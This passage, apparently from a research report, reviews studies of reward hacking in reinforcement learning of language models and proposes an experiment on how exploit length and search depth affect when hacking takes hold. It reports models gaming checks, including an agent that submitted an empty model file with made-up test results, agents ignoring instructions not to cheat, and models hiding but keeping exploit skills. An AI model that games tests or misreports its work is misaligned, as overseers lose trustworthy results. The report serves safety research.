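Prompt order also affected onset. Runs that began with the easiest problems reached onset earlier than runs with many of the other orders, possibly because the difficult problems are then grouped late in training, when few honest solutions compete with hacks. Deng and colleagues used a simulator to design four other orders. Onset came 96.6% later on average with these than with four ordinary orders, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before onset. The loophole and the set of problems stayed the same, so an experimenter who compares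 a short exploit with a long one should use the same prompt order for both.

#### Predicting onset from smaller runs

SimHack, the simulator, tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else for each prompt. At each simulated step it draws rollouts from these probabilities, finds which ones scored above their group's average, and adjusts the probabilities for that prompt and for others. It learns the size of these adjustments from real training runs.

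In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict onset for the 4-billion-parameter model under eight training setups. They gave SimHack the larger model's starting behavior, estimated from samples, but no data from its training. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of each setup to predict another five gave an error of 23.5%.

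Both methods had zero error on one of the eight setups. It used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 7 × 10⁻⁵, and probably most of its runs never reached onset and so were assigned the same final step. If onset time is inversely proportional to the learning rate, this change would move an onset at step 100 to step 233, while the larger model's runs with the overwriting loophole averaged 193 steps. Without this setup, SimHack still does better, with an average error of 12.9% compared with 26.9%, but the zero error is weak evidence of how well it predicts the effect of a lower learning rate.

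SimHack has no variable for an exploit's length, but Deng and colleagues fitted it separately for each loophole. If a longer exploit spreads more slowly, the fitted adjustments would be smaller and SimHack could still be accurate, so its accuracy is not evidence against the simplicity hypothesis. Fitting SimHack to a short exploit and using it without changes to predict a long one would test the hypothesis.

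#### A rare hack that won

One result from the Lazy runs seems hard to explain by reachability. Among rollouts that passed only the example tests, ordinary incorrect programs were relatively common and obvious hardcoding was much rarer, yet hardcoding eventually dominated. One hardcoded program returned the right numbers for the example grids and zero for almost everything else.

A preference for simplicity could explain this, since "copy the example answers" is one short rule that works on every problem. Reward could also explain it, because a wrong attempt at a real algorithm usually fails the examples too, while a hardcoded answer passes reliably. The wrong algorithms that do pass are specific to their problems, so rewarding one teaches the model little about the next problem. The prompts also asked for minimal code, which may have favored hardcoding on its own. To separate these explanations,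 an experiment would need two exploits that pass equally often and transfer equally well between problems but differ in length.

### Why starting rates can mislead

Lyu and colleagues found that exposure predicts which exploit takes hold first. Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher initial hacking rate can take longer to reach onset. These results are compatible because Lyu and colleagues compared exploits within one run, where the model, problems and learning rate are the same, while Deng and colleagues compared starting models and training setups, where all of these can differ.

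Suppose one model hacks in 0.1% of rollouts and solves about 7% of problems, while another hacks in 0.3% and solves about 80%. In a group of 16 rollouts with one hack, the weaker model typically also has one honest solution, so the hack gets an advantage of about +2.6. The stronger model typically has 12 honest solutions, so its hack gets only about +0.5. The stronger model hacks three times as often, but training reinforces its hacking only about half as strongly overall.

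*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) measures the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which takes honest success into account. When that share started at one half, accepted answers became more common throughout training while correct answers became rarer. When it started at one tenth, both became more common throughout the recorded training. In the example above, hacks make up 1.4% of the weaker model's accepted answers and 0.4% of the stronger model's, so the weaker model is more at risk by this measure.

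An average rate also doesn't show which prompts the hacks occur on. In SimHack, rewarding a hack on one prompt can make hacking more likely on others, and some prompts have a much larger effect than others. Two models with the same average rate can therefore have different onsets if one hacks mostly on the influential prompts. Exposure is still the right quantity to match when two exploits compete in the same run. To compare separate runs, an experimenter also has to match honest success and the training setup, and preferably the distribution of hacks over prompts.

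### Larger models

SimHack's accuracy suggests that model size mattered for the overwriting exploit mainly because it changed the model's starting behavior. Adjustments learned from the smaller model worked for the larger one once the simulator had the larger model's initial probabilities. However, the evidence covers only two sizes from one model family and an exploit that takes little skill to write.

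Other studies find no consistent effect of size:

- *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models hacked less under an improved reward, but the lowest rate, at 32 billion parameters, was still 11.9%.
- *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against a weak judge. A panel of other judges scored the larger models' answers higher, but the share of the weak judge's newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate at all three sizes.
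- The UK AI Security Institute ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and the more capable ones weren't more likely to, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

These mixed results aren't surprising, because a larger model may be better at a six-step exploit but also better at the honest task, so it has less to gain from cheating. The two effects can cancel in the total hack rate even while the exploits become more elaborate. None of these results are broken down by the exploits' description length or search depth, so we can't tell from a flat rate whether larger models had begun to reach the deeper ones.

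### Prior training

Models of similar size can respond differently to the same training. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the number puzzle, Khalifa and colleagues found exploits in 17% of Qwen3-8B's HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, compared with 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B's rate was 3% after fine-tuning, so most of its increase came during reinforcement learning.

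*Reward Hacking Benchmark* compares two much larger models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share a 671-billion-parameter architecture and the same pretraining. V3's later training relied mainly on supervised examples, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and the gap appeared in all four families of tasks.

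The benchmark gives models multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data or searching logs, that contain shortcuts like those in ordinary evaluation software. When V3 exploited these tasks, it mostly read files that gave away answers, while R1-Zero more often skipped steps or tampered with the evaluation. In one task that required training and testing a model, R1-Zero read the script that checks submissions, found that it never loads the model, and submitted an empty model file along with made-up test results.

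This comparison fits the idea that reinforcement learning teaches models to exploit, but all of the two models' later training differed. V3's supervised examples may have made it less willing to cheat, or R1-Zero may have become more persistent and explored more files. Neither model was trained on the benchmark's tasks, so the comparison also can't show how either would respond to reward for a particular exploit.

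#### Are exploits chosen because they are simpler?

The benchmark's harder tasks have two to ten times as much data, tighter limits and more decoys. The median successful honest solution took 23 tool calls (commands or other actions) on these tasks, compared with 12 on the standard ones. All 13 models exploited more often on the harder tasks. The study attributes this to exploits becoming easier for the agent to find than honest solutions.

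More exploits may simply result from more tool calls, if a model has a fixed chance of finding and using a shortcut at each call. We can calculate this chance from the standard tasks and use it to predict the exploit rate on the harder ones.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks | Prediction from a fixed chance per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
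| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |

The prediction is off by at most three percentage points for the seven models that exploited most on the standard tasks, so these models need not have compared the length of the exploit with that of the honest solution. The calculation is rough because it applies the same typical numbers of calls to every model and to both honest and dishonest runs.

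The six models with low rates exploited more on the harder tasks than predicted. Any one of these gaps might be due to chance. For example, V3's true rate on standard tasks could be as high as 2.6%, which would predict 4.9% on the harder ones. But the predictions were too low for all six models, so something else probably contributed. Perhaps training against cheating is less effective when honest attempts keep failing. This explanation also doesn't depend on the exploit's length or a preference for short solutions.

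The available exploits may also have differed between the easier and harder tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* says they were the same in both versions, but elsewhere it lists decoys among the materials that an agent might misuse. The decoys added to the harder tasks may therefore have given agents more temptations.

The study also argues that securing the environment works by making exploits more complex. Its four security measures together cut exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8%. But one of them removed the folder containing hidden answers, which eliminates a loophole rather than making it more complex to exploit.

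### What a low exploit rate can hide

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public comparison of safety risks in AI models. It reports reward-hacking rates of 0.7% to 9.5% for the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models and much higher rates for other companies' models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

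Differences in training are a more likely cause of this range than differences in the ability to find exploits, though the rates alone can't prove it. GPT-6.2 Astra is very unlikely to be worse at searching a file system than Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from Google's lighter line.

Cheating rates also depend on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. That was still the lowest rate in the comparison, but nearly three times its rate in Gray Swan's scenarios. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. Such instructions don't remove any knowledge of how to cheat, and they don't always work. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), agents sometimes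 ignore instructions not to cheat even while referring to them in their reasoning.

Beigi and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a model can stop using exploits without losing the ability to find them. When they switched partway through training to a reward that checked the real solution, models largely stopped hacking, but when asked directly, they could still identify ways to fool the flawed tests. Hacking quickly resumed when the flawed reward returned. When the team closed only some loopholes, models moved to the ones that still earned reward. These were open models trained for the experiment, so the result shows that training can hide such an ability but doesn't show that it has done so in any particular commercial model.

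Asking a model to look for exploits is therefore a useful check on a low exploit rate. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) describes a system that directs coding agents to audit benchmarks and identify possible reward hacks. A model that reports a flaw in an audit but never exploits it in ordinary work has shown that it can find the flaw. In an experiment on complexity, the audit should cover every planted loophole, because a model might find the short ones easily and the long ones only with help.

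Frontier agents carried out multi-step exploits in 2026, as the evaluation organization METR described in its August report on how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. However, nobody assigned these exploits a description length beforehand or measured how often the agents would have tried them before training. We also don't know how many equally rewarding exploits the agents missed, or whether they passed over a shorter one. An agent that searched well would eventually find a long exploit even if its training had favored short ones, while an agent that searched badly might never find it even without that preference.

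## A complete experiment with numbers

No published study appears to have trained models on exploits while varying description length and search depth independently. The experiment proposed here would do that. Nobody has run it, so its predictions come from arithmetic and smaller studies.

### The closest precedents

Among studies of reward hacking, the one by Wang and colleagues comes closest to a complete experiment, because it measured how soon a habit appeared and how quickly it spread. But it didn't fix the complexity or starting frequency of any habit in advance. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* graded search depth in six levels but trained no models.

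Two other studies varied complexity in training without any loophole. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models on math problems that each appeared twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. The wrong answers followed a rule that added a number from a table with 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. Krestnikov measured how much probability the models gave to the right answer compared with the wrong one, where 50% means no preference. In models with 86 million parameters, the right answer's share rose from 55.6% with one entry to 71.8% with 64, but the models had only half learned the long tables and spread their probability over wrong answers that other entries would have produced. When Krestnikov counted all of those wrong answers, the right answer's share with 64 entries was 51.3%. An experiment with tables therefore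 needs a measure that distinguishes a half-learned table from a rejected one.

In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small recurrent networks to steer a hidden counter into a winning state. With supervision, the networks could track every counter. From reward alone, they recovered most of the available information about counters with two or three states, but only about a third for counters with 11. A second result suggests that complexity doesn't fully explain this pattern. Under a weaker training algorithm, five times as much training raised the networks' success rate on a three-state counter from 51% to 95% of the best possible rate, but didn't help with parity, which has only two states. The networks learned to track parity too when Allchin added small rewards for progress, so they had probably failed before because the reward signal didn't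 lead them to the rule.

### The grid

The main part of the proposed experiment uses the tag tables described earlier, where a wrong solution can pass if it ends with the tag that a hidden table gives for its task's category. The table has 1, 8 or 64 entries. The checker rewards either every match, one in four, or one in 16. The model comes in three sizes, for example 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The experiment runs each of the 27 combinations with five random seeds, for a total of 135 runs.

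The other settings can follow Lyu and colleagues: 300 training steps, 32 tasks per step, eight rollouts per task and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Their runs took 4.8 hours on average on a single GPU, so the grid would take about 650 GPU-hours. The true total is probably higher. Their runs took 2.7 hours when an exploit took over and shortened the answers, but 5.5 to 7 hours otherwise. Here, a model that has learned the right tag still writes a program before it, so its answers may stay long. Larger models also need more GPU time. Deng and colleagues needed about 49 GPU-hours for each run with a 4-billion-parameter model, and at that rate the 45 largest runs alone would take 2,200 GPU-hours.

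### Checks before the grid

The first check is that the starting model chooses its tags evenly. In a sample of 4,000 solutions, each of the 16 tags should appear about 250 times, give or take 15. A tag that appears 400 times has 1.6 times the intended exposure, which could bring its onset forward by more than a third. The 64-entry table also requires even choices within each category, but 4,000 solutions contain only about four examples of each tag per category. Reading the tag probabilities directly from the model is easier, and fine-tuning can even them out if necessary.

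Next, the experimenter checks whether each model can learn each table at all. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on correctly tagged solutions tests whether it can store 64 entries. Each run in the grid has only one loophole open, so the runs that reward every match also test whether reinforcement learning can teach each table by itself. These runs should go first because their results calibrate the predictions for the others.

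Then the experimenter has to make the honest task equally hard for all three models. A larger model solves more tasks, so each model needs its own set of tasks, on which it succeeds in about 5% of attempts. The experimenter can build this set by having the model attempt every candidate task 64 times and keeping the tasks it solves between one and six times.

The low success rate matters most when the checker rewards only one match in 16, because an exploit spreads only if it passes more often than the average attempt. A wrong solution with the right tag would pass about 6% of the time, well below the 17% of hard problems that the model used by Lyu and colleagues solved honestly. The tag can still spread, because the model can attach it to any solution, right or wrong. If the model solves 5% of tasks, solutions with the right tag pass 11% of the time and others 5%. If it solves 17%, the figures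 are 22% and 17%, a much smaller relative difference.

### What each hypothesis predicts

Nearly all of the 256 rollouts per step are wrong, and about 16 have the right tag by chance. The checker rewards about 16, 4 or 1 matches per step. If onset takes about 500 rewarded matches, near the middle of the range that Lyu and colleagues observed, the one-entry table should reach onset near step 31, 125 or 500, respectively. A 300-step run would end before the last of these.

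The formula they fitted to their own onsets predicts earlier onsets, near steps 16, 67 and 280. The last is an extrapolation, though, because no exploit in their main runs took hold with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step. The first one-entry runs will give a better estimate than 500.

For a learner that treats every entry separately, the wait again grows in proportion to the number of entries.

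| Table | Length | Every match pays | One in four pays | One in 16 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 entry | 4 bits | Step 31 | Step 125 | Step 500 |
| 8 entries | 32 bits | Step 250 | Step 1,000 | Step 4,000 |
| 64 entries | 256 bits | Step 2,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 32,000 |

This is the baseline for a learner with no preference, and only three of its nine onsets fall within 300 steps. If every run stopped at 300 steps, models would not learn most of the long tables under either hypothesis. The experimenter should therefore extend two combinations to 900 steps: one entry with one match in 16 rewarded, and eight entries with every match rewarded. That takes about 288 GPU-hours. Leaving out the 8-entry and 64-entry tables at the two lower reward rates would save the same amount. The only loss would be the chance to see a model learn faster than the baseline. The experimenter could also continue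 five runs of the smallest model to step 3,000 on the 64-entry table with every match rewarded, which would take another 216 GPU-hours.

If reachability is the whole explanation, the 8-entry table should reach onset by about step 250. A preference for simplicity should delay that onset, and delay the 64-entry table even more relative to its own baseline. Lower rewards delay onset under both hypotheses, so comparing reward levels only measures the effect of exposure.

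The effect of model size is easier to isolate here than in most studies, because all three models choose their tags evenly and a larger one is no more likely to find the right tag at the start. If all three learn the long tables later than the short ones, the preference for simpler exploits persists with scale, at least over this range. If the delay shrinks as the models grow, a developer shouldn't rely on it.

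The baseline could be wrong, because real networks don't learn like a list of separate probabilities. The experimenter can measure a baseline directly by switching off seven of the eight entries, so that only one group of categories earns reward. The remaining entry still gets two matches per step, with the same reward for each, as in the full table. If the entry takes 250 steps to learn alone and 600 in the full table, the other seven entries caused the delay.

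### Short against long

In a second set of runs, two loopholes are open at once. Each solution now ends with either a tree or a river. The same tree passes on every task, while the right river depends on an 8-entry table. Either exploit earns the reward every time, and a solution can use only one. Before reinforcement learning, the experimenter fine-tunes the model until it uses each exploit in 5% of its solutions and picks the right river as reliably as the right tree.

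A sample of 4,000 solutions measures a rate of 5% only to within about 7% of its value, so two exploits that appear equally common could easily differ in frequency by a tenth. Two further versions therefore use the swap described earlier. One starts the short exploit at 8% and the long one at 2%, and the other reverses these rates. In the softmax model, the exploit that starts at 2% never grows by more than a third.

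When preparing such contests, Lyu and colleagues trained a seeded model only if its exploits kept their intended order in at least 90% of resamples of the measurements. They rebuilt a failed model only once, with shares they had chosen in advance. These rules stop an experimenter from adjusting the seeding until it gives a convenient result. Three versions, three model sizes and five seeds make 45 runs.

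### A separate test of search depth

The tag is easy to find in all of these runs. To vary how hard an exploit is to find, the experimenter needs one whose rule stays short as the search gets deeper. Hiding a file behind more folders wouldn't work, because each choice among ten folders adds 3.3 bits to the rule.

Suppose instead that the model runs six commands before each solution, choosing from ten. A wrong solution passes if the first one, three or six commands were all `refresh`, a command that otherwise does nothing. Stating the number takes at most three bits. If the model chooses its commands evenly, and onset again takes 500 rewards, the predictions are:

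| `refresh` commands needed | Chance per rollout | Expected in 76,800 rollouts | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 7,680 | Step 20 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 77 | Step 1,950 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.08 | Step 2 million |

A model that has just run `refresh` may be more likely to run it again, so the experimenter should measure the longer sequences one command at a time, as with the answer key, instead of relying on the table.

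In half of these runs, half of the tasks include a hint line that states how many `refresh` commands make the checker accept a solution. If the model follows the hint half the time, every version earns 64 rewards per step, and onset should come within about ten steps at all three depths. The tasks without a hint then show whether the model has learned the exploit or only how to follow the hint. If the six-command version still spreads more slowly, it may be because longer sequences fail more often, as with the answer key.

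With one model size and five seeds, this makes 30 runs. Here is the whole budget at 4.8 hours per 300 steps, including one more control described below.

| Part | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Main grid | 135 | 648 |
| Extensions to 900 steps | | 288 |
| Extensions to 3,000 steps | | 216 |
| One of eight entries alone, 900 steps | 15 | 216 |
| Random-payment control | 15 | 72 |
| Short against long | 45 | 216 |
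| Search depth | 30 | 144 |
| Total | 240 | 1,800 |

In the random-reward control, the checker rewards the same number of wrong solutions but picks them at random, whatever their tags. This control is needed because a tag might become common for reasons unrelated to the table. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) cites earlier findings that reinforcement learning can amplify spurious rewards in Alibaba's Qwen models.

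### Analysis

Each run gives one onset, which is the first of two consecutive evaluations in which at least half of the wrong solutions have the right tag. The experimenter should choose this threshold in advance but also try others, because the onset of a slow exploit depends heavily on it. Wang and colleagues tried 12 pairs of thresholds. The onset of the three-part format ranged from step 301 to step 443, while the onset of the stock phrase stayed between steps 91 and 95.

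A survival regression estimates how long an event takes when some of the runs end before it happens. A suitable one here is

$$\log t = a - b\log x + g\log c + \text{error}$$

where $t$ is the onset, $x$ is the number of rewarded matches per entry at each step before training changes anything, and $c$ is the number of entries. Description length is $4c$ bits, so $\log c$ can stand in for it. If only exposure matters, $b$ is about 1 and $g$ about 0. A $g$ of 0.33 would mean that an 8-entry table takes twice as long as a one-entry table with the same exposure per entry.

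Counting matches per entry avoids mistaking the ordinary added difficulty of learning eight things instead of one for an effect of length. Model size can be included as a separate term, along with a term that lets $g$ differ between sizes.

If a run has no onset, we know only that the onset would have come after the last step, and the regression uses the probability of that. If we instead recorded the last step as the onset, as Deng and colleagues did, an onset at step 500 would count as 300, and the fourfold difference between onsets at steps 125 and 500 would look like a 2.4-fold one. The 8-entry and 64-entry tables with one match in four paid would both get an onset of 300, as if the longer table were no harder. When some other exploit takes over a run first, the regression should treat the planted exploit as unfinished from that step on, as Lyu and colleagues did.

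The seed is the unit of replication. A run's 76,800 rollouts and 64 categories all depend on the same weights, so they count as one observation. Runs that begin from the same fine-tuned model aren't fully independent either. The 12 runs in which Lyu and colleagues saw an exploit take hold began from three fine-tuned models, so the team also repeated its comparison with starting models as the unit. In the proposed experiment, each seed gets its own starting model and its own random table. If onsets vary as much as they did in that study, five seeds can detect a delay of about 60% between two combinations. Pooling the three model sizes lowers the detectable delay to about 30%.

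Before the first run, the experimenter writes down the predicted onset for every combination, a range around it, and the smallest delay that would count as a preference. Lyu and colleagues recorded ranges that extended almost twofold in either direction from their predictions. In the six runs with two seeded exploits, onset came at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. A range that wide can include an error of that size, so the prediction for the 8-entry table should be based on the average of its 15 runs.

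### Three invented sets of results

**All the results in this table are invented** to show how one would read the experiment. Each onset is the median over 15 runs, and each contest figure is the number of times out of 15 that the short exploit won.

| Measurement | Baseline | Invented set A | Invented set B | Invented set C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 entry, every match pays | 31 | 30 | 32 | 31 |
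| 1 entry, one in four pays | 125 | 120 | 134 | 128 |
| 8 entries, every match pays | 250 | 240 | 640 | 400 |
| One of the 8 entries alone | 250 | 255 | 260 | 245 |
| 64 entries, share of matches at step 3,000 | 87% | 84% | 8% | 45% |
| Short exploit wins from ahead | | 15 | 15 | 11 |
| Short exploit wins from level | | 8 | 15 | 9 |
| Short exploit wins from behind | | 1 | 13 | 5 |

Invented set A supports the reachability hypothesis. The 8-entry table appears at the time predicted from its exposure, and the 64-entry table is only slightly slower than the baseline. In the contests, the exploit that starts ahead almost always wins. A developer who gets these results should expect more elaborate exploits as models get better at searching, at least exploits with rules of up to 256 bits.

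Set B supports the simplicity hypothesis. The same entry takes 260 steps alone and 640 as part of the full table, so $g$ is about 0.45. The short exploit also wins 13 contests in which it started with a quarter of the long one's frequency, which neither rarity nor reward can explain. It would still be worth checking that the model picked the right river as reliably as the right tree throughout training.

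Set C is ambiguous. The 8-entry table is 60% late, more than chance would easily produce in 15 runs. But if the logs show the model learning one category at a time, with long plateaus in between, that would point to interference between the entries. The contests don't settle the question, because the short exploit wins from behind five times and the long one four times, which may just be noise. A sensible next step would be to repeat the contests with a 64-entry river table, which should make a preference for short rules easier to see, while noise would still favor neither side.

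### How the experiment can go wrong

Several problems could produce a convincing but false result. Most leave a sign in the logs.

| Problem | Sign |
|---|---|
| Unplanned loophole | The checker accepts solutions that are neither correct nor rewarded matches |
| Familiar exploit | The starting model uses it far more often than its designed depth implies |
| Hint that reveals a test | The model's reasoning mentions a test or a trap, and it avoids the hinted action |
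| Learned refusal | The model describes the exploit but doesn't use it until it has permission |
| Partial rule that already pays | The share of matches stops at a recognizable level |
| Crowding out | The planted exploit becomes rarer while another behavior fills the groups |

Finding an unplanned loophole requires a second checker that the model can't influence. Lyu and colleagues ran one on every answer, and two people also labeled 150 responses without seeing the program's verdicts. The sample deliberately included wrong answers that the judge had accepted but that matched no known exploit.

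A random table can't be familiar to the model, but `refresh` might be if the model has a habit of repeating such commands. A hint could make the model suspicious. To test for that, the experimenter can add the same kind of hint about a command that has no effect. If the model avoids that command too, it is reacting to the hint rather than the exploit.

Refusal is most likely in the search-depth runs, where the hint more or less describes how to cheat. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, all five models hacked less when ordered to follow a game's rules than when only given the rules, and less still when hacking was banned. A few extra runs that explicitly permit hacking show how much of the gap is due to refusal.

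Like the 64-entry table, the 8-entry table can be approximated by a short rule. A model that always writes the same one of the eight tags matches 12.5% of the time, even if all eight are different. The experimenter should use eight different tags, which shortens the full rule from 32 bits to 29, and watch for runs that stay near 12.5%. Such a run may reflect a preference for the short rule or too few matches to learn the rest. The run with one entry alone helps to distinguish these explanations.

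The grid opens only one loophole at a time because exploits can crowd each other out. Lyu and colleagues planted 14 exploits in each run and got at most two onsets per run, because the first exploit to spread left little room for the others. Honest solutions can also crowd out an exploit. If a model goes from solving 5% of its tasks to 60%, the number of wrong solutions with the right tag falls from about 15 per step to six, and each rewarded match gets a smaller advantage. A long table could then fail to reach onset because the model got better at programming.
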